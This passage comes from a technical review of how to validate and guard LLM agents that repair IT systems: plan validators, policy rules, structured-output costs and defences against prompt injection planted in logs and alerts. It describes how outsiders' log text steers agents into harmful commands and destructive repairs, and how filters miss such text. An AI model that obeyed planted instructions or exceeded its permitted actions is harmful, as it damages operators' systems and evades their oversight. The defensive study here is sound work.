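At that point the interpreter, the ordinary program that carries out the plan, stops. It also stops when a tool fails or a field is missing from a result, and it never tries to repair the plan. An unfinished task is mostly a nuisance for an assistant that reads email, but stopping the checkout plan after the second step leaves customers on the standby, which is tolerable for an hour but perhaps not for a weekend. Stopping is safe only if the shop can tolerate every intermediate state. The validator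 can test this in advance by applying a rule such as "some running service receives the traffic" to each of those states.

SPA also has a stricter mode that tracks where data came from and rejects plans that would pass untrusted data to a sensitive tool. In tests on office, travel and banking tasks, the stricter mode reduced the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, and its tracking rules stopped about 53% of runs before execution. Girrens and Wang used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, so the absolute figures are probably low for current systems. A stronger model would still have the same problem, because many legitimate tasks require acting on outside data. Repairs are an extreme case because nearly all of them depend on telemetry.

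### Policy rules

A valid plan reaches its goal, but the shop may still not want it to run. *Policy rules* decide this from the action, its target and the context, including who is asking, how many machines the plan affects and whether a maintenance window is open. Here is one for rollbacks, in which the first matching line applies:

```
rollback_release on service T:
  BLOCK      if the agent's account may not deploy to T
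  BLOCK      if this plan, plus all plans in the past hour,
             would start or replace more than 20 copies
  ESCALATE   if a release freeze covers T
  ALLOW      otherwise
```

The three-step plan starts 10 copies and replaces 10, so it just meets the limit. During a sale with a release freeze, the plan goes to a person. The second line has to count copies across the whole plan and the past hour. If the limit were 10 copies per action, a plan with fifty 10-copy actions would pass, and so would fifty plans with one such action each. The last line is safe only if the validator blocks every action type that has no rule of its own.

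A validator can apply many such rules using only the action types and targets in a plan, but any other context it needs comes from separate records, which may be out of date. *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, 2026) describes Agent-Lock, a validator for agents that respond to security incidents. It blocks any shutdown or isolation of machines with the top importance grade. It copies the grades from the company's inventory once an hour and caches them for up to 60 minutes, so a decision could rest on a grade nearly two hours old. It sensibly treats any machine missing from the inventory as top grade.

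Agent-Lock also has rules about sequences. More than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds go to a person, even if each would be acceptable alone. Addington's experiment tested only the checks on individual plans, not these sequence rules. It used GPT-4 and 50 synthetic incidents, with five runs each. On unusual but harmless events, the agent took a wrong or destructive action in 14% of cases without a validator, 10% with a schema check alone and none with the full checks. The share of real threats it handled correctly fell from 98% without a validator to 96% with the schema check and 94% with the full checks. The suite is small and Addington wrote both the cases and the rules, so the zero is weak evidence about incidents that nobody anticipated. The small difference between no check and a schema check is more informative, because it fits what a schema can and can't detect.

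A validator can do more than accept or reject a proposed action. *Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, presents the *Guarded Incident Response Agent* (GIRA), which separates proposing a tool call from authorising it. Its gate can block a call, rewrite it into a safer one such as a dry run, or escalate it to a person. In 2,250 simulated runs over five incidents, the full gate reduced the average blast radius, a measure of how much of the system an action affects, from 0.736 to 0.145. It also increased the number of steps needed to resolve an incident from 2.4 to 4.7. These runs used a script in place of a language model, and a real model might be faster or slower to find another way to resolve the incident after a refusal.

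Rewriting a call is riskier in a multi-step plan than on its own, because later steps may depend on its effects. If the gate turns start_standby into a dry run, no copies start, so the precondition for shift_traffic is no longer met. Software that edits a step must therefore revalidate the rest of the plan from the state the edited step will leave.

### Models that propose, verifiers that check

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a general form of this arrangement in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). A language model generates a plan, external critics test it and report any faults, and the loop repeats until the plan passes. Any guarantee that the plan is correct comes entirely from the critics. The model can also convert a plan into the format a critic needs and help experts describe the actions. Kambhampati's related essay, *Can Large Language Models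 Reason and Plan?* (2024), treats the model as a source of good guesses that carry no guarantee until a verifier certifies them.

One argument for this design was that models planned badly on their own, but that argument is now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new problems in PDDL and checked every answer with VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner, limited to 30 minutes per problem, solved 234. GPT-3.5 had solved none. Some of the valid plans had hundreds of steps.

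The results also show why a verifier is still necessary. The best model failed on 115 problems, and a language model can return a wrong plan that looks right, so the experimenters discarded every plan that VAL rejected. GPT-5 also solved fewer problems when Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings, falling from 205 to 152, although Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only to 231. A company whose services have opaque internal names may therefore get worse plans than one whose services are called "checkout" and "payments".

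These problems came with a complete and correct description of the actions. Results were less favourable in studies with less tidy inputs. *DisasterBench* (2026) had 14 models chain together tools for disaster response and recorded the first error in each faulty plan. A wrong choice of tool accounted for 48.8% of first errors, wrongly connected parameters for 35.8%, and faulty structure for only 15.4%. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that leading models often failed to produce a complete solution when constraints interacted. It judged answers with checklists rather than a classical validator, so its results aren't directly comparable with those from VAL.

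### A proof holds for the description

Suppose release v42 also changed the format in which checkout stores orders, and v41 can't read the new format. The three-step plan is still valid by the table above, because every listed precondition holds and the goal holds at the end. Even a validator proved correct would accept it. But after the rollback, checkout would fail on every order placed since 14:02. The table is missing the precondition "v41 can read the stored orders", which is obvious only to someone who knows about the format change.

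Every guarantee in this section is proved only for the written description of the system, which people have to write and keep accurate. Classical planning also normally treats any fact missing from the state as false. If the monitoring software fails to report a rollout in progress, the validator checks the plan as if there were none. For operations, it is safer to treat an unreported fact as unknown and reject any plan that depends on it.

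*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on the work involved. Its system gives every tool a contract, with preconditions and a guaranteed result, and translates company policies into logical formulas about sequences of calls. The model then writes a plan with branches, such as one that looks up an airline booking and cancels it if the customer made it within the past 24 hours. Software works through every branch, keeping a formula for what is known at each point, and passes the resulting conditions to Dafny, an automated program verifier. Dafny tries to prove that every call meets its contract, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the policies. A plan with one branch for "under 24 hours" and another for "over 24 hours" would fail the second test, because a booking exactly 24 hours old matches neither branch. The airline plan above fails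 the third, because the policy also requires a check that the customer hasn't flown any of the flights.

Writing the descriptions took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. A language model drafted them, and people checked each clause against the policy. Although the policies for airline bookings, retail orders and file handling were short, He and colleagues found while auditing the results that they had encoded some rules wrongly and left others out. A running cluster has more parts, and no document lists all its rules.

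With every component switched on, Soteria had no violations on any task with any of four models. But the software that blocked forbidden calls used the same formulas as the scoring, so the score would not count breaches of any rule the formulas left out. The task completion results are more useful. On the airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% without a violation, compared with 56.0% for the best alternative. On the file and terminal tasks, which most resemble operations work, it completed 18.6% without a violation, compared with 11.6%.

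Addington's proof shows how code can fall short of the theorem it is supposed to implement. The theorem states that no permitted action can disrupt a top-grade machine, and its examples of disruptive actions are isolating a host, shutting it down, revoking a user and changing access rules. The paper's sample rule blocks only the first two. Addington calls the sample representative, so the full rule set may cover the others. The theorem also assumes that the grades are correct and that actions have no side effects beyond those in the model. If a top-grade machine depends on a low-grade one and the model omits that dependency, shutting down the low-grade machine would violate the second assumption without breaking any rule.

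Several methods reduce the work of writing rules, though none removes it. A closed action vocabulary helps most, because engineers write preconditions once for each action type rather than for each plan. The rules in *SAGE* (2026), for household tasks in a simulator, came to about 250 handwritten lines. *Safe and Adaptive Cloud Healing* (2026) instead learns from past data how recovery actions change a cloud system, which replaces the risk of missing rules with the risk of wrong predictions. When engineers rewrite a system description, the tool in *D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) can prove that the old and new versions solve the same problems, but both versions may share a mistake about the real system.

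The objection shows a limit on what a validator can guarantee, but it is a weak reason to do without one. Without a written description, the same assumptions remain in the model or in an engineer's head, where nobody can test them. After the failed rollback, the shop can add one precondition about stored orders, and the validator will apply it to every later plan, though it still won't cover rules that nobody has yet learned from an accident.

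### Fixing the plan or replanning

Many agents never write a whole plan for a validator to check. In ReAct, a common design, the model chooses one action, observes the result and then chooses the next. According to *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), this makes the agent more flexible when a tool returns something unexpected, but calling the model for every action adds cost and delay. A validator for such an agent can compare each action with the current state and the history, but it can't detect that the agent has started something it will be unable to finish, such as moving traffic to the standby when v41 is no longer stored.

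A fixed plan can be checked as a whole against rules, and text that turns up during execution can't change its steps. But the plan's quality is limited by the information the model had when writing it. SPA is the strictest, calling the planner once per request and making no second attempt even if validation fails. Soteria allows eight attempts at a plan that verifies, and in conversations it writes a new plan at each turn. With Claude Opus 4.6, this raised the average cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80. On the file and terminal tasks, where one plan was enough, Soteria cost $0.43 per task and the unguarded agent cost $0.97, partly because the plan avoided wasted steps.

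Verifying a plan achieves little if the agent then departs from it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) notes that when a planner is paired with a ReAct executor, nothing usually forces the executor to follow the plan. Soteria's normal mode also lets the executor, a language model, choose its tools. On the airline tasks, verifying the plan reduced violations only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. Verifying the plan and also blocking forbidden calls as they came up reduced both counts to zero. For changes to a live system, it is safer to use a conventional program that can only execute the accepted steps, as in SPA.

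Checking a whole plan suits repair better than diagnosis. Clark and colleagues' agents began with a long series of read commands that no one could have planned in advance, because each result determined what to look at next. Running such commands one at a time does little harm if the agent's account can't change anything. Once the agent has settled on a cause, it can write the complete repair, with branches for the outcomes it can foresee, and submit it for validation.

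When the executor looks up targets just before running a step, it should also check the step's preconditions. If a colleague has stopped the standby in the meantime, the executor halts before shift_traffic, and the agent writes a new plan from the current state. The new plan goes through full validation, and the copies already changed count towards its limit.

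## Experiments on the cost of structured output

A validator can only check plans that arrive in a fixed form. That form may make the model reason worse, or it may have no place for the repair an incident needs. Most of the evidence on these drawbacks comes from school mathematics, letter puzzles, logic and general tool use. The evidence from operations is mainly a collection of Kubernetes schemas that researchers used to test decoding engines.

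### Accepting a schema and enforcing it

An engine can accept a schema and still fail to produce output that fits it. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured acceptance and valid output separately. They assembled 9,558 schemas from real software and ran six engines on all but the easiest and hardest collections. They counted a schema as accepted if the engine processed it without an error, and as covered in practice if the output also passed an ordinary schema validator.

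Each of the four open engines ran with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and had one attempt per schema, with 40 seconds to compile and another 40 to generate. The baseline was the same model with the schema in its prompt and no engine.

| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid output | Kubernetes: accepted | Kubernetes: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | – | 56% |
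| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 98% | 91% |
| Llamacpp | 98% | 95% | 98% | 76% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 98% | 57% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 12% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 21% | 21% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | under 1% | – |

Outlines accepted nearly every Kubernetes schema but produced valid output for only 57% of them, about the same as the model without Outlines. Geng and colleagues attribute its failures mainly to timeouts. Outlines often took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to handle limits on list length and lists of permitted values. OpenAI's service rejected most Kubernetes schemas but produced valid output for every one it accepted. OpenAI's percentages aren't directly comparable with those of the open engines, because a different model generated the text.

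Silently permitting invalid text is a worse failure than a timeout or rejection, which is at least visible. The researchers tested for it with the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which pairs schemas with examples that an engine should allow or block, in 45 categories. XGrammar had compilation errors in only three categories but let invalid examples through in 38, while Guidance had compilation errors in 25 and let invalid examples through in one. For an operations agent, Guidance's pattern is safer because an engineer can discover a compilation error before any incident.

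The Guidance project hosts the benchmark, and its own engine scored best on most measures. The figures also date from January 2025, so they are better evidence of the gap than of which engine to choose now. The engines did handle small schemas better, and a plan with a few action types is closer to the function calls in the table than to a full Kubernetes object. However, filling the plan's schema from a live inventory adds the long lists of permitted values that slowed Outlines down. Operators should test their own schema at full size and include some deliberately invalid plans.

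As *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) notes, JSONSchemaBench concentrates on coverage and speed rather than the accuracy of the content.

### The dispute over reasoning

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that format requirements make models reason worse. They gave five models school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names, and a puzzle about tracking objects as people swap them. The models answered in ordinary text or in a structured format, with nine variants of each prompt.

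On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% when answering in plain text and 49.3% when the prompt prescribed a JSON schema. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.1% to 48.9%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash hardly changed. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4%, but about 60% of its JSON answers to these problems failed to parse, which may account for most of the fall. All these losses came from prompt instructions, without token masking.

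The order of the fields also hurt performance, as it could in the checkout plan. On the letter puzzle, every GPT-3.5 Turbo response in JSON mode gave the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer.

Structured output did better on classification. In JSON mode, for example, Gemini 1.5 Flash was markedly more accurate at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. Choosing an action type from a short list is a similar task, but finding the cause of an incident is not.

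Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, disputed the finding about reasoning. Kurt's company, .txt, specialises in structured generation and so has an interest in the outcome, but the criticisms are specific. One of the JSON prompts included the instruction to "use the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or show the schema. Tam and colleagues had also used a second language model to extract the answers. On one set of recorded text responses, measured accuracy was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with the second model and 61% with a more tolerant pattern, so the extraction method alone could change a score by 26 percentage points.

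When Kurt reran the three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, structured output scored slightly higher on each: 78% against 77% on maths, 77% against 73% on letters, and 44% against 41% on objects. Geng and colleagues also found no loss on these tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, with their four open engines scoring 0 to 4 points above free generation.

Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, repeated Kurt's test and confirmed the result for Llama but not for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's scores for text and schema were close on maths and letters, but on the object puzzle it scored 95.1% in text and 89.8% with an enforced schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 92.7% and 65.9%. Kurt's criticism refutes the claim that structure generally harms reasoning, but a particular model can still score much lower with an enforced schema on a particular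 task.

### Leaving room to reason

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh et al., 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect some harm from structured output. Suppose an agent has to decide whether a fault in one service could reach another through a chain of dependencies, and the schema permits only "yes" or "no". The model then has to answer in a single step, and its fixed number of layers limits how much it can compute in that step, however long the chain is.

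In one step, a model with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that constant-depth circuits can handle. Deciding whether one point in a directed graph is reachable from another is among the hardest problems in the class NL. Most theorists believe that NL contains problems outside TC⁰. If so, no model with a fixed number of layers can decide reachability in one step for graphs of every size. A suitable model can decide it if given enough room to write intermediate steps.

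The remedy is to put the reasoning into the grammar:

```
permitted output = free reasoning, then an answer that fits the schema
```

The CRANE decoding method alternates between free text for reasoning and masked text for the formal parts. It scored up to 10 percentage points above the baselines on symbolic maths and logic problems. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a simpler version, in which the model reasons freely until a trigger switches the mask on. A trigger that can occur in the middle of the reasoning may start the mask too early, so the method uses the model's end-of-text marker as the trigger. The switch adds 5 to 20 tokens.

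The theorem applies to schemas that leave no room for reasoning, and to inputs of unlimited size. Its conclusion doesn't apply when the schema has a free-text field before the action, so the theorem can't predict how much accuracy, if any, a model would lose on a plan with such a field.

### Does the cost persist in 2026?

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models and four commercial ones. The reasoning tasks were competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. The table gives some of the models' averages across these three tasks, with hidden reasoning switched off. The last two columns show the change from free text, in percentage points.

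| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (open) | 67.1% | −6.8 | −9.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B (open) | 72.7% | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.9 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +4.7 | +1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +1.9 | +4.3 |

The loss persists in the open models and in GPT-5 nano, but not in the three newer commercial models. Across the open models and four formats, requesting the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered them by a further 1.6. Because most of this loss comes from the request, corrections for distorted sampling such as ASAp and SHIM, which change only the decoder, could recover only a limited part of it on tasks like these.

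Constraining a model to a familiar output format is safer. Enforcing XML on GPT-5.4 nano cut its maths score by 59 points because the model filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. Enforcing JSON did not cause this problem. A company that invents its own plan language should test whether enforcing it causes similar failures before relying on it.

Separating the reasoning from the formatting recovered most of the loss. In one version, the open models answered freely and then converted the answer to the structured format in a second call. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. When the model instead reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before giving a single structured answer, accuracy improved in 43 comparisons and worsened in 11.

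Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, defend enforcement with a short proof. Since masking divides each permitted token's probability by *Z*, the total for all permitted tokens, a complete valid answer *y* of *n* tokens has the probability:

```
q(y) = p(y) / (Z1 × Z2 × ... × Zn)
```

Every *Z* is at most 1, so *q(y)* is at least *p(y)*. Masking therefore can't make the correct answer less likely if the schema permits that answer and the prompt and reasoning stay the same.

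The proof is sound, but it compares masking with a single unconstrained attempt and counts an invalid answer as no better than a wrong one. In the earlier example with openings A and B, suppose B is the right repair. Without the mask, 10% of attempts produce B, 0.9% produce a valid plan starting with A, and 89.1% produce an invalid plan, which the validator rejects. The mask leaves accuracy at 10% but raises the share of valid, wrong plans that could run from 0.9% to 90%. Experiments for operations should therefore report valid wrong answers separately from invalid ones.

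Nguyen and colleagues tested open models on maths and letter puzzles. With the same prompt and output format, models scored at least as well when the format was enforced as when it was not. On a harder puzzle with eight names, enforcing the format raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 69.3% to 81.1% when it reasoned inside the JSON, and from 79.5% to 83.9% when it reasoned first and wrote the JSON afterwards. Some of the other gains reflect strict scoring. Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 86.7% on maths in JSON, but the test counted correct JSON as a failure if the model had put it in a code block.

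Much of the gain came from giving the engine more information about the answer. For Llama 3 8B on the four-name puzzle, enforcing JSON after free reasoning left the score at 53.6%, and requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. A list of existing services can constrain an action plan in a similar way, but the list has to match the prompt. In another test, the prompt's labels for film reviews were "Positive" and "Negative", but the engine permitted only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing", and accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points.

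Structured output needs more caution with small models and in self-criticism. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that following a schema can use a significant part of the capacity of a model with fewer than three billion parameters, which may then give a correctly formatted but wrong answer. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), a model reviewed its own answers under an enforced structure. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 38.0%, as 23 correct answers became wrong and 11 wrong ones became correct. The drop is borderline by the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.059), but it is a reason to let an agent explain a failed plan in ordinary text before it writes a new one.

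None of these reasoning tests involved diagnosing a running system. Lee and colleagues also warn against applying their results to function calling, where a schema defines what is correct as well as how to present it. The commercial models they tested were small, and the schemas were simple. On this evidence, a team using a recent commercial model with JSON has little reason to expect a large loss, though it should still test this on its own incidents. A team running an open model should let it diagnose in free text, constrain only the plan, and never pass the free text to the executor.

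### Code against typed actions

A fixed vocabulary may also make some repairs impossible. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued for the opposite design in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. In their system, CodeAct, every action is Python code. One action can store a result, repeat a call for every item in a list and branch on what it finds. It can also use existing software packages instead of requiring a separate tool for each function. Models have seen far more code in training than any particular tool-call format.

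The main experiment tested 17 models on 82 tasks in web browsing, finance, travel planning, science and information processing. Most tasks needed several tools, and the models had at most ten turns. Code was the best format, or tied for best, for 12 of the 17 models. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text commands and 52.4% with JSON. It needed 5.5 turns on average with code and 7.6 with JSON. Claude Instant solved more tasks with JSON (31.7%) than with code (20.7%).

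When each task needed only one tool call, code was comparable or better for most models, but its advantage was smaller. This suggests that code helps mainly by combining calls. The JSON actions in the experiment were single calls, so they were less expressive than the JSON plans of SPA, Girrens and Wang's planning agent, which can include variables, branches and loops. Such plans might close part of the gap with code and still be open to inspection. The ten-turn limit also penalised any format that needed more turns.

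The 20-point advantage can't be assumed to hold in operations, because the models are about three years old and none of the tasks involved repairing a live system. The score counted correct final answers, with no deduction for damage done along the way. Ji and colleagues did count such damage, but all their agents had a command line, so their results can't show how many errors a closed vocabulary would have prevented.

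A direct comparison would test one model with typed actions, with Python and with a shell, keeping the faults and permissions the same. It would have to count incidents the agent couldn't repair as well as harmful changes. If it counted only harmful changes, a vocabulary that permits no actions would score best.

### The reviewed script as a compromise

Some incidents need a step that nobody put in the vocabulary. Suppose again that release v42 stored orders in a format that v41 can't read. Before the rollback, someone has to convert every order placed since 14:02. A vocabulary of restarts and rollbacks has no action for this, but it could include an action that runs a script after a person has approved it:

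```json
{"type": "run_reviewed_script",
 "target": "order_database",
 "parameters": {"script": "convert_orders.py",
                "fingerprint": "9f2c41d7",
                "max_orders": 4000}}
```

The model writes the script, and an engineer reads and approves it. The fingerprint, shortened here, is a number computed from the approved text. The executor recomputes it just before running the script and stops if the two numbers differ, so a file swapped after the review won't run.

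The schema can check this action's fields but not what the script does. A validator can no longer get the preconditions and effects from the action type, so the engineer has to supply them, perhaps during an outage. A policy rule also can't count how many orders a loop will change. The limit of 4,000 orders protects the database only if software outside the script enforces it.

Ordinary mistakes also become possible again. The script might read 14:02 as local time when the database stores times in UTC, and convert the wrong orders. If it stops halfway, some orders will be in the old format and some in the new, and perhaps neither release can read them all.

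Letting the model write scripts also helps an attacker. Text planted in a log can't add an action type to a closed vocabulary, but it can influence a script that the model writes after reading the log. The attacker then has to get one plausible line past a reviewer, such as one that downloads the script's conversion rules from a web address. The attacker could change those rules after approval, and the fingerprint would still match.

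The executor can limit the damage by running the script from an account that can change only the orders table and has no network access. It can test the conversion on a copy of the database first. It can run the conversion on the real database as a single transaction, which either completes or leaves the data unchanged. Even with these limits, the script could convert every order wrongly, and the engineer may not notice.

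A safer version uses scripts that engineers wrote and tested before the incident, so the model supplies only the parameters. The vocabulary is again closed, provided the executor passes each parameter as a separate value. If it pastes them into a shell command, a service name containing a semicolon can start a second command. Teams can build a library of these scripts from the ones they approve during incidents. For example, if the order conversion is needed twice, an engineer can turn it into a typed action with its own preconditions.

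## Tests with hostile logs and alerts

An agent reads telemetry before it writes a plan, and outsiders can write part of that telemetry. If someone tries to log in to the shop with a name that doesn't exist, the shop's log may record that user X is not registered, where X is whatever the visitor typed. Page addresses and browser descriptions reach logs in the same way. The visitor needs no account and no access to the logging software. When the agent later searches the log for a fault, the visitor's words appear in the model's input next to genuine error messages. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, treats telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to.

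Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, found that outsiders with no privileged access could get operations agents that had a shell to adopt harmful repairs in most trials. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, also let eight models issue free-form commands, and measured how often each tried to run a command planted in a cloud log. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model. Telling the models to report findings without fixing anything reduced the rate to below 2% for all of them except Llama, whose rate was still 30.0%. Llama also issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, so an agent that treats log text as instructions is a risk even without an attack.

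### Removing outsiders' text

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, replaces outsiders' text before the agent reads it. The preparation takes place before the agent goes into service:

1. Software lists the application's public entry points, and engineers can add any that it missed.
2. It sends a unique, harmless marker through each entry point, then searches the logs, measurements and traces for that marker. Any field that contains the marker is one that outsiders can write.
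3. For each affected type of log entry, a language model writes a pattern that separates the fixed wording from the variable fields. Software tests the pattern on entries filled with random characters. Traces and other strictly structured data need no such pattern, because software can derive a schema from them directly.

During operation, AIOpsShield replaces each value in an untrusted field with a label, so the agent might read that "User#12" is not registered. The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can tell when one visitor caused forty errors. Engineers can still read the original text.

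Preparation produced 84, 12 and 132 templates for three test applications. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. The test favoured the defence, however, because AIOpsShield and the attack use the same software to find entry points, so any that the software overlooks would have gone untested. Pasquini and colleagues also warn that some telemetry may have too little structure for a pattern to capture, and they recommend checking the patterns by hand. A new release can add new log messages, so engineers would have to repeat the preparation as the application changes. AIOpsShield also doesn't protect the agent's other inputs. A support ticket, for example, consists mostly of a customer's own words, and replacing them would leave little to read.

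AIOpsShield barely changed the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks, but the test could have missed a loss. On 12 diagnosis and repair tasks with three runs each, an agent using GPT-4.1 succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it. The agent failed five of the tasks in every run under both conditions, so those tasks could not show whether the defence made it worse. All 12 tasks involved either a wrong network port or a missing database user, and neither fault depends on what visitors typed. A checkout service that crashes on surnames with an apostrophe would be a harder case, because AIOpsShield's label would hide the apostrophe from the agent.

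Security response is harder still because text written by outsiders is often the evidence. A URL may contain the attempted break-in, and a model that sees only a label in place of the URL can't judge it. Designers of security agents therefore tend to let the text through, filter out what looks like an instruction to the model, and restrict what the agent can do afterwards.

### A closed vocabulary for security response

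*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that combines a filter with a restricted set of actions. SIEM and XDR software collects security alerts from many machines and responds to them. The four authors tested their own design, and three of them work for Clone Systems, a company in Cyprus.

A model with 14 billion parameters reads a summary of related alerts and an excerpt from the log. It can propose six types of action: block a network address, end a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user account, or run a script built from a template. The model supplies the argument, such as the address to block, but never writes the command.

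Ordinary software turns each planned action into a command in three steps. It first confirms that the action is on the list of allowed actions and that the argument has the right form. An address, for instance, must match a strict pattern for network addresses. The software then inserts the argument into a command template for the machine's operating system. Finally, before the command runs, it checks that the program is on an approved list and scans the arguments for shell characters and destructive patterns. An address with a second command attached would fail these checks. The system also limits the number of actions per cycle and waits before acting on the same target again, so a burst of alerts can't trigger an unlimited series of commands.

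Koutidis and colleagues ran two tests. One measured how well the filter recognises hostile text, and the other examined which actions the model proposes.

### What the filter detected

The filter uses NeMo Guardrails, an open toolkit from Nvidia. One model call checks the incoming text for instructions aimed at the model. If the text passes, the main model answers, and another call checks the answer for personal data and infrastructure details.

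The test ran 200 hostile inputs and 1,000 harmless log lines through the filter and, for comparison, asked the same model directly to classify each one. The filter raised detection from 25.0% to 94.5%, with one false alarm among the harmless lines. The median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, mostly because harmless text has to pass through three model calls in turn. Koutidis and colleagues consider this acceptable for responses that already take minutes, but too slow for decisions such as whether to let someone log in.

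They also tried two ways to reduce the cost:

| Arrangement | Hostile inputs detected | False alarms | Model calls per request | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25.0% | 0% | 1 | 0.31 s |
| Full filter | 94.5% | 0.1% | 3.00 | 14.14 s |
| Pattern check, then full filter | 95.0% | 0.1% | 2.88 | 14.11 s |
| Small model first, full filter only for suspicious text | 58.0% | 0% | 1.15 | 0.18 s |

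The small model saved time because most requests were harmless and skipped the full filter, but it also let many hostile inputs through. When the full filter rechecked everything the small model passed, detection returned to 95.0%, but the average number of calls rose to 3.64 per request.

The figure of 94.5% is weak evidence of how the system would handle attempts to cause a wrong repair. Koutidis and colleagues took 150 of the 200 inputs from published collections of jailbreak prompts, which ask a model for harmful content, and embedded them in realistic log entries. The other 50 were disguised versions of the same prompts. A request for criminal advice looks out of place in a server log, whereas a false explanation of a fault followed by a plausible remedy looks like something an engineer might have written.

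Other filters did far worse on text of that second kind. In Pasquini and colleagues' tests, three ready-made detectors caught 0%, 0% and 15% of the misleading entries. The filters that Shah tested flagged at most one of 32 planted texts, although they detected the same texts outside a log. Koutidis and colleagues instructed their filter to distinguish a log that describes an attack from one that contains instructions, so it might do better on misleading telemetry, but they didn't test this.

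*Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study that addresses the question more directly. It used the same toolkit as the larger study but a different model, and the two studies share two authors. The researchers planted text in 20 security alerts to manipulate the model's response. The filter stopped 18. One of the two it missed attempted unauthorised tool use, and the other took control of the model. With only 20 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 68% and 99%.

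The two studies also got different results with fixed patterns. Koutidis and colleagues' pattern check caught all 50 disguised inputs, but they had designed it to undo the four disguises they used. The pattern check in Gazani and colleagues' system caught 3 of 20. Patterns are worth having as a first step because they take almost no compute to run, but catching known disguises is weak evidence that they will catch new ones.

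A filter also needs a procedure for the alerts it blocks. In Koutidis and colleagues' design, the main model never receives a blocked alert. The line containing the planted text may be the only record of a real intrusion, so someone has to look at it. Gazani and colleagues raise a separate high-priority alert for this purpose. They are less careful with the model's answers, because they use a language model to check whether the proposed action is on the approved list, which a few lines of ordinary code can do without error.

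### What the live trial showed

For the second test, Koutidis and colleagues staged three attacks on a working installation with one connected machine. They sent 54 alerts to the model, which produced 41 proposals.

| Staged attack | Alerts | Proposals | What the model proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 26 | 36 | Block the attacker's address, as expected |
| Remote command shell | 14 | 1 | End a process, as expected, but the wrong one |
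| Misuse of a valid account | 14 | 4 | Block an address instead of disabling the account |

Of the 41 proposals, 36 (88%) were correct. But all 36 came from one attack and named the same address, so they amount to one correct decision made many times. The other two attacks generated 28 alerts and five proposals, and none of those proposals had both the expected action and the right target.

The live trial included repairs but little hostile text. Koutidis and colleagues mention one alert with a planted instruction, for which the model still proposed the correct block. The filter test had hostile text but no repairs, so neither test measured how often planted text makes this system choose a harmful action.

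Koutidis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the controls stopped both kinds of error, the wrong process and the wrong action. The trial ran in a mode that requires manual approval, so all 41 proposals were waiting for a person and the system dispatched none. The paper states that the validator "would not dispatch" the command aimed at the wrong process. This is an inference from the validator's rules, and it may well be right, because the model had taken the target from another field of the alert, and text from that field would fail a check for a process number. But a number from the wrong field could pass, and the command would then end whichever process had that number.

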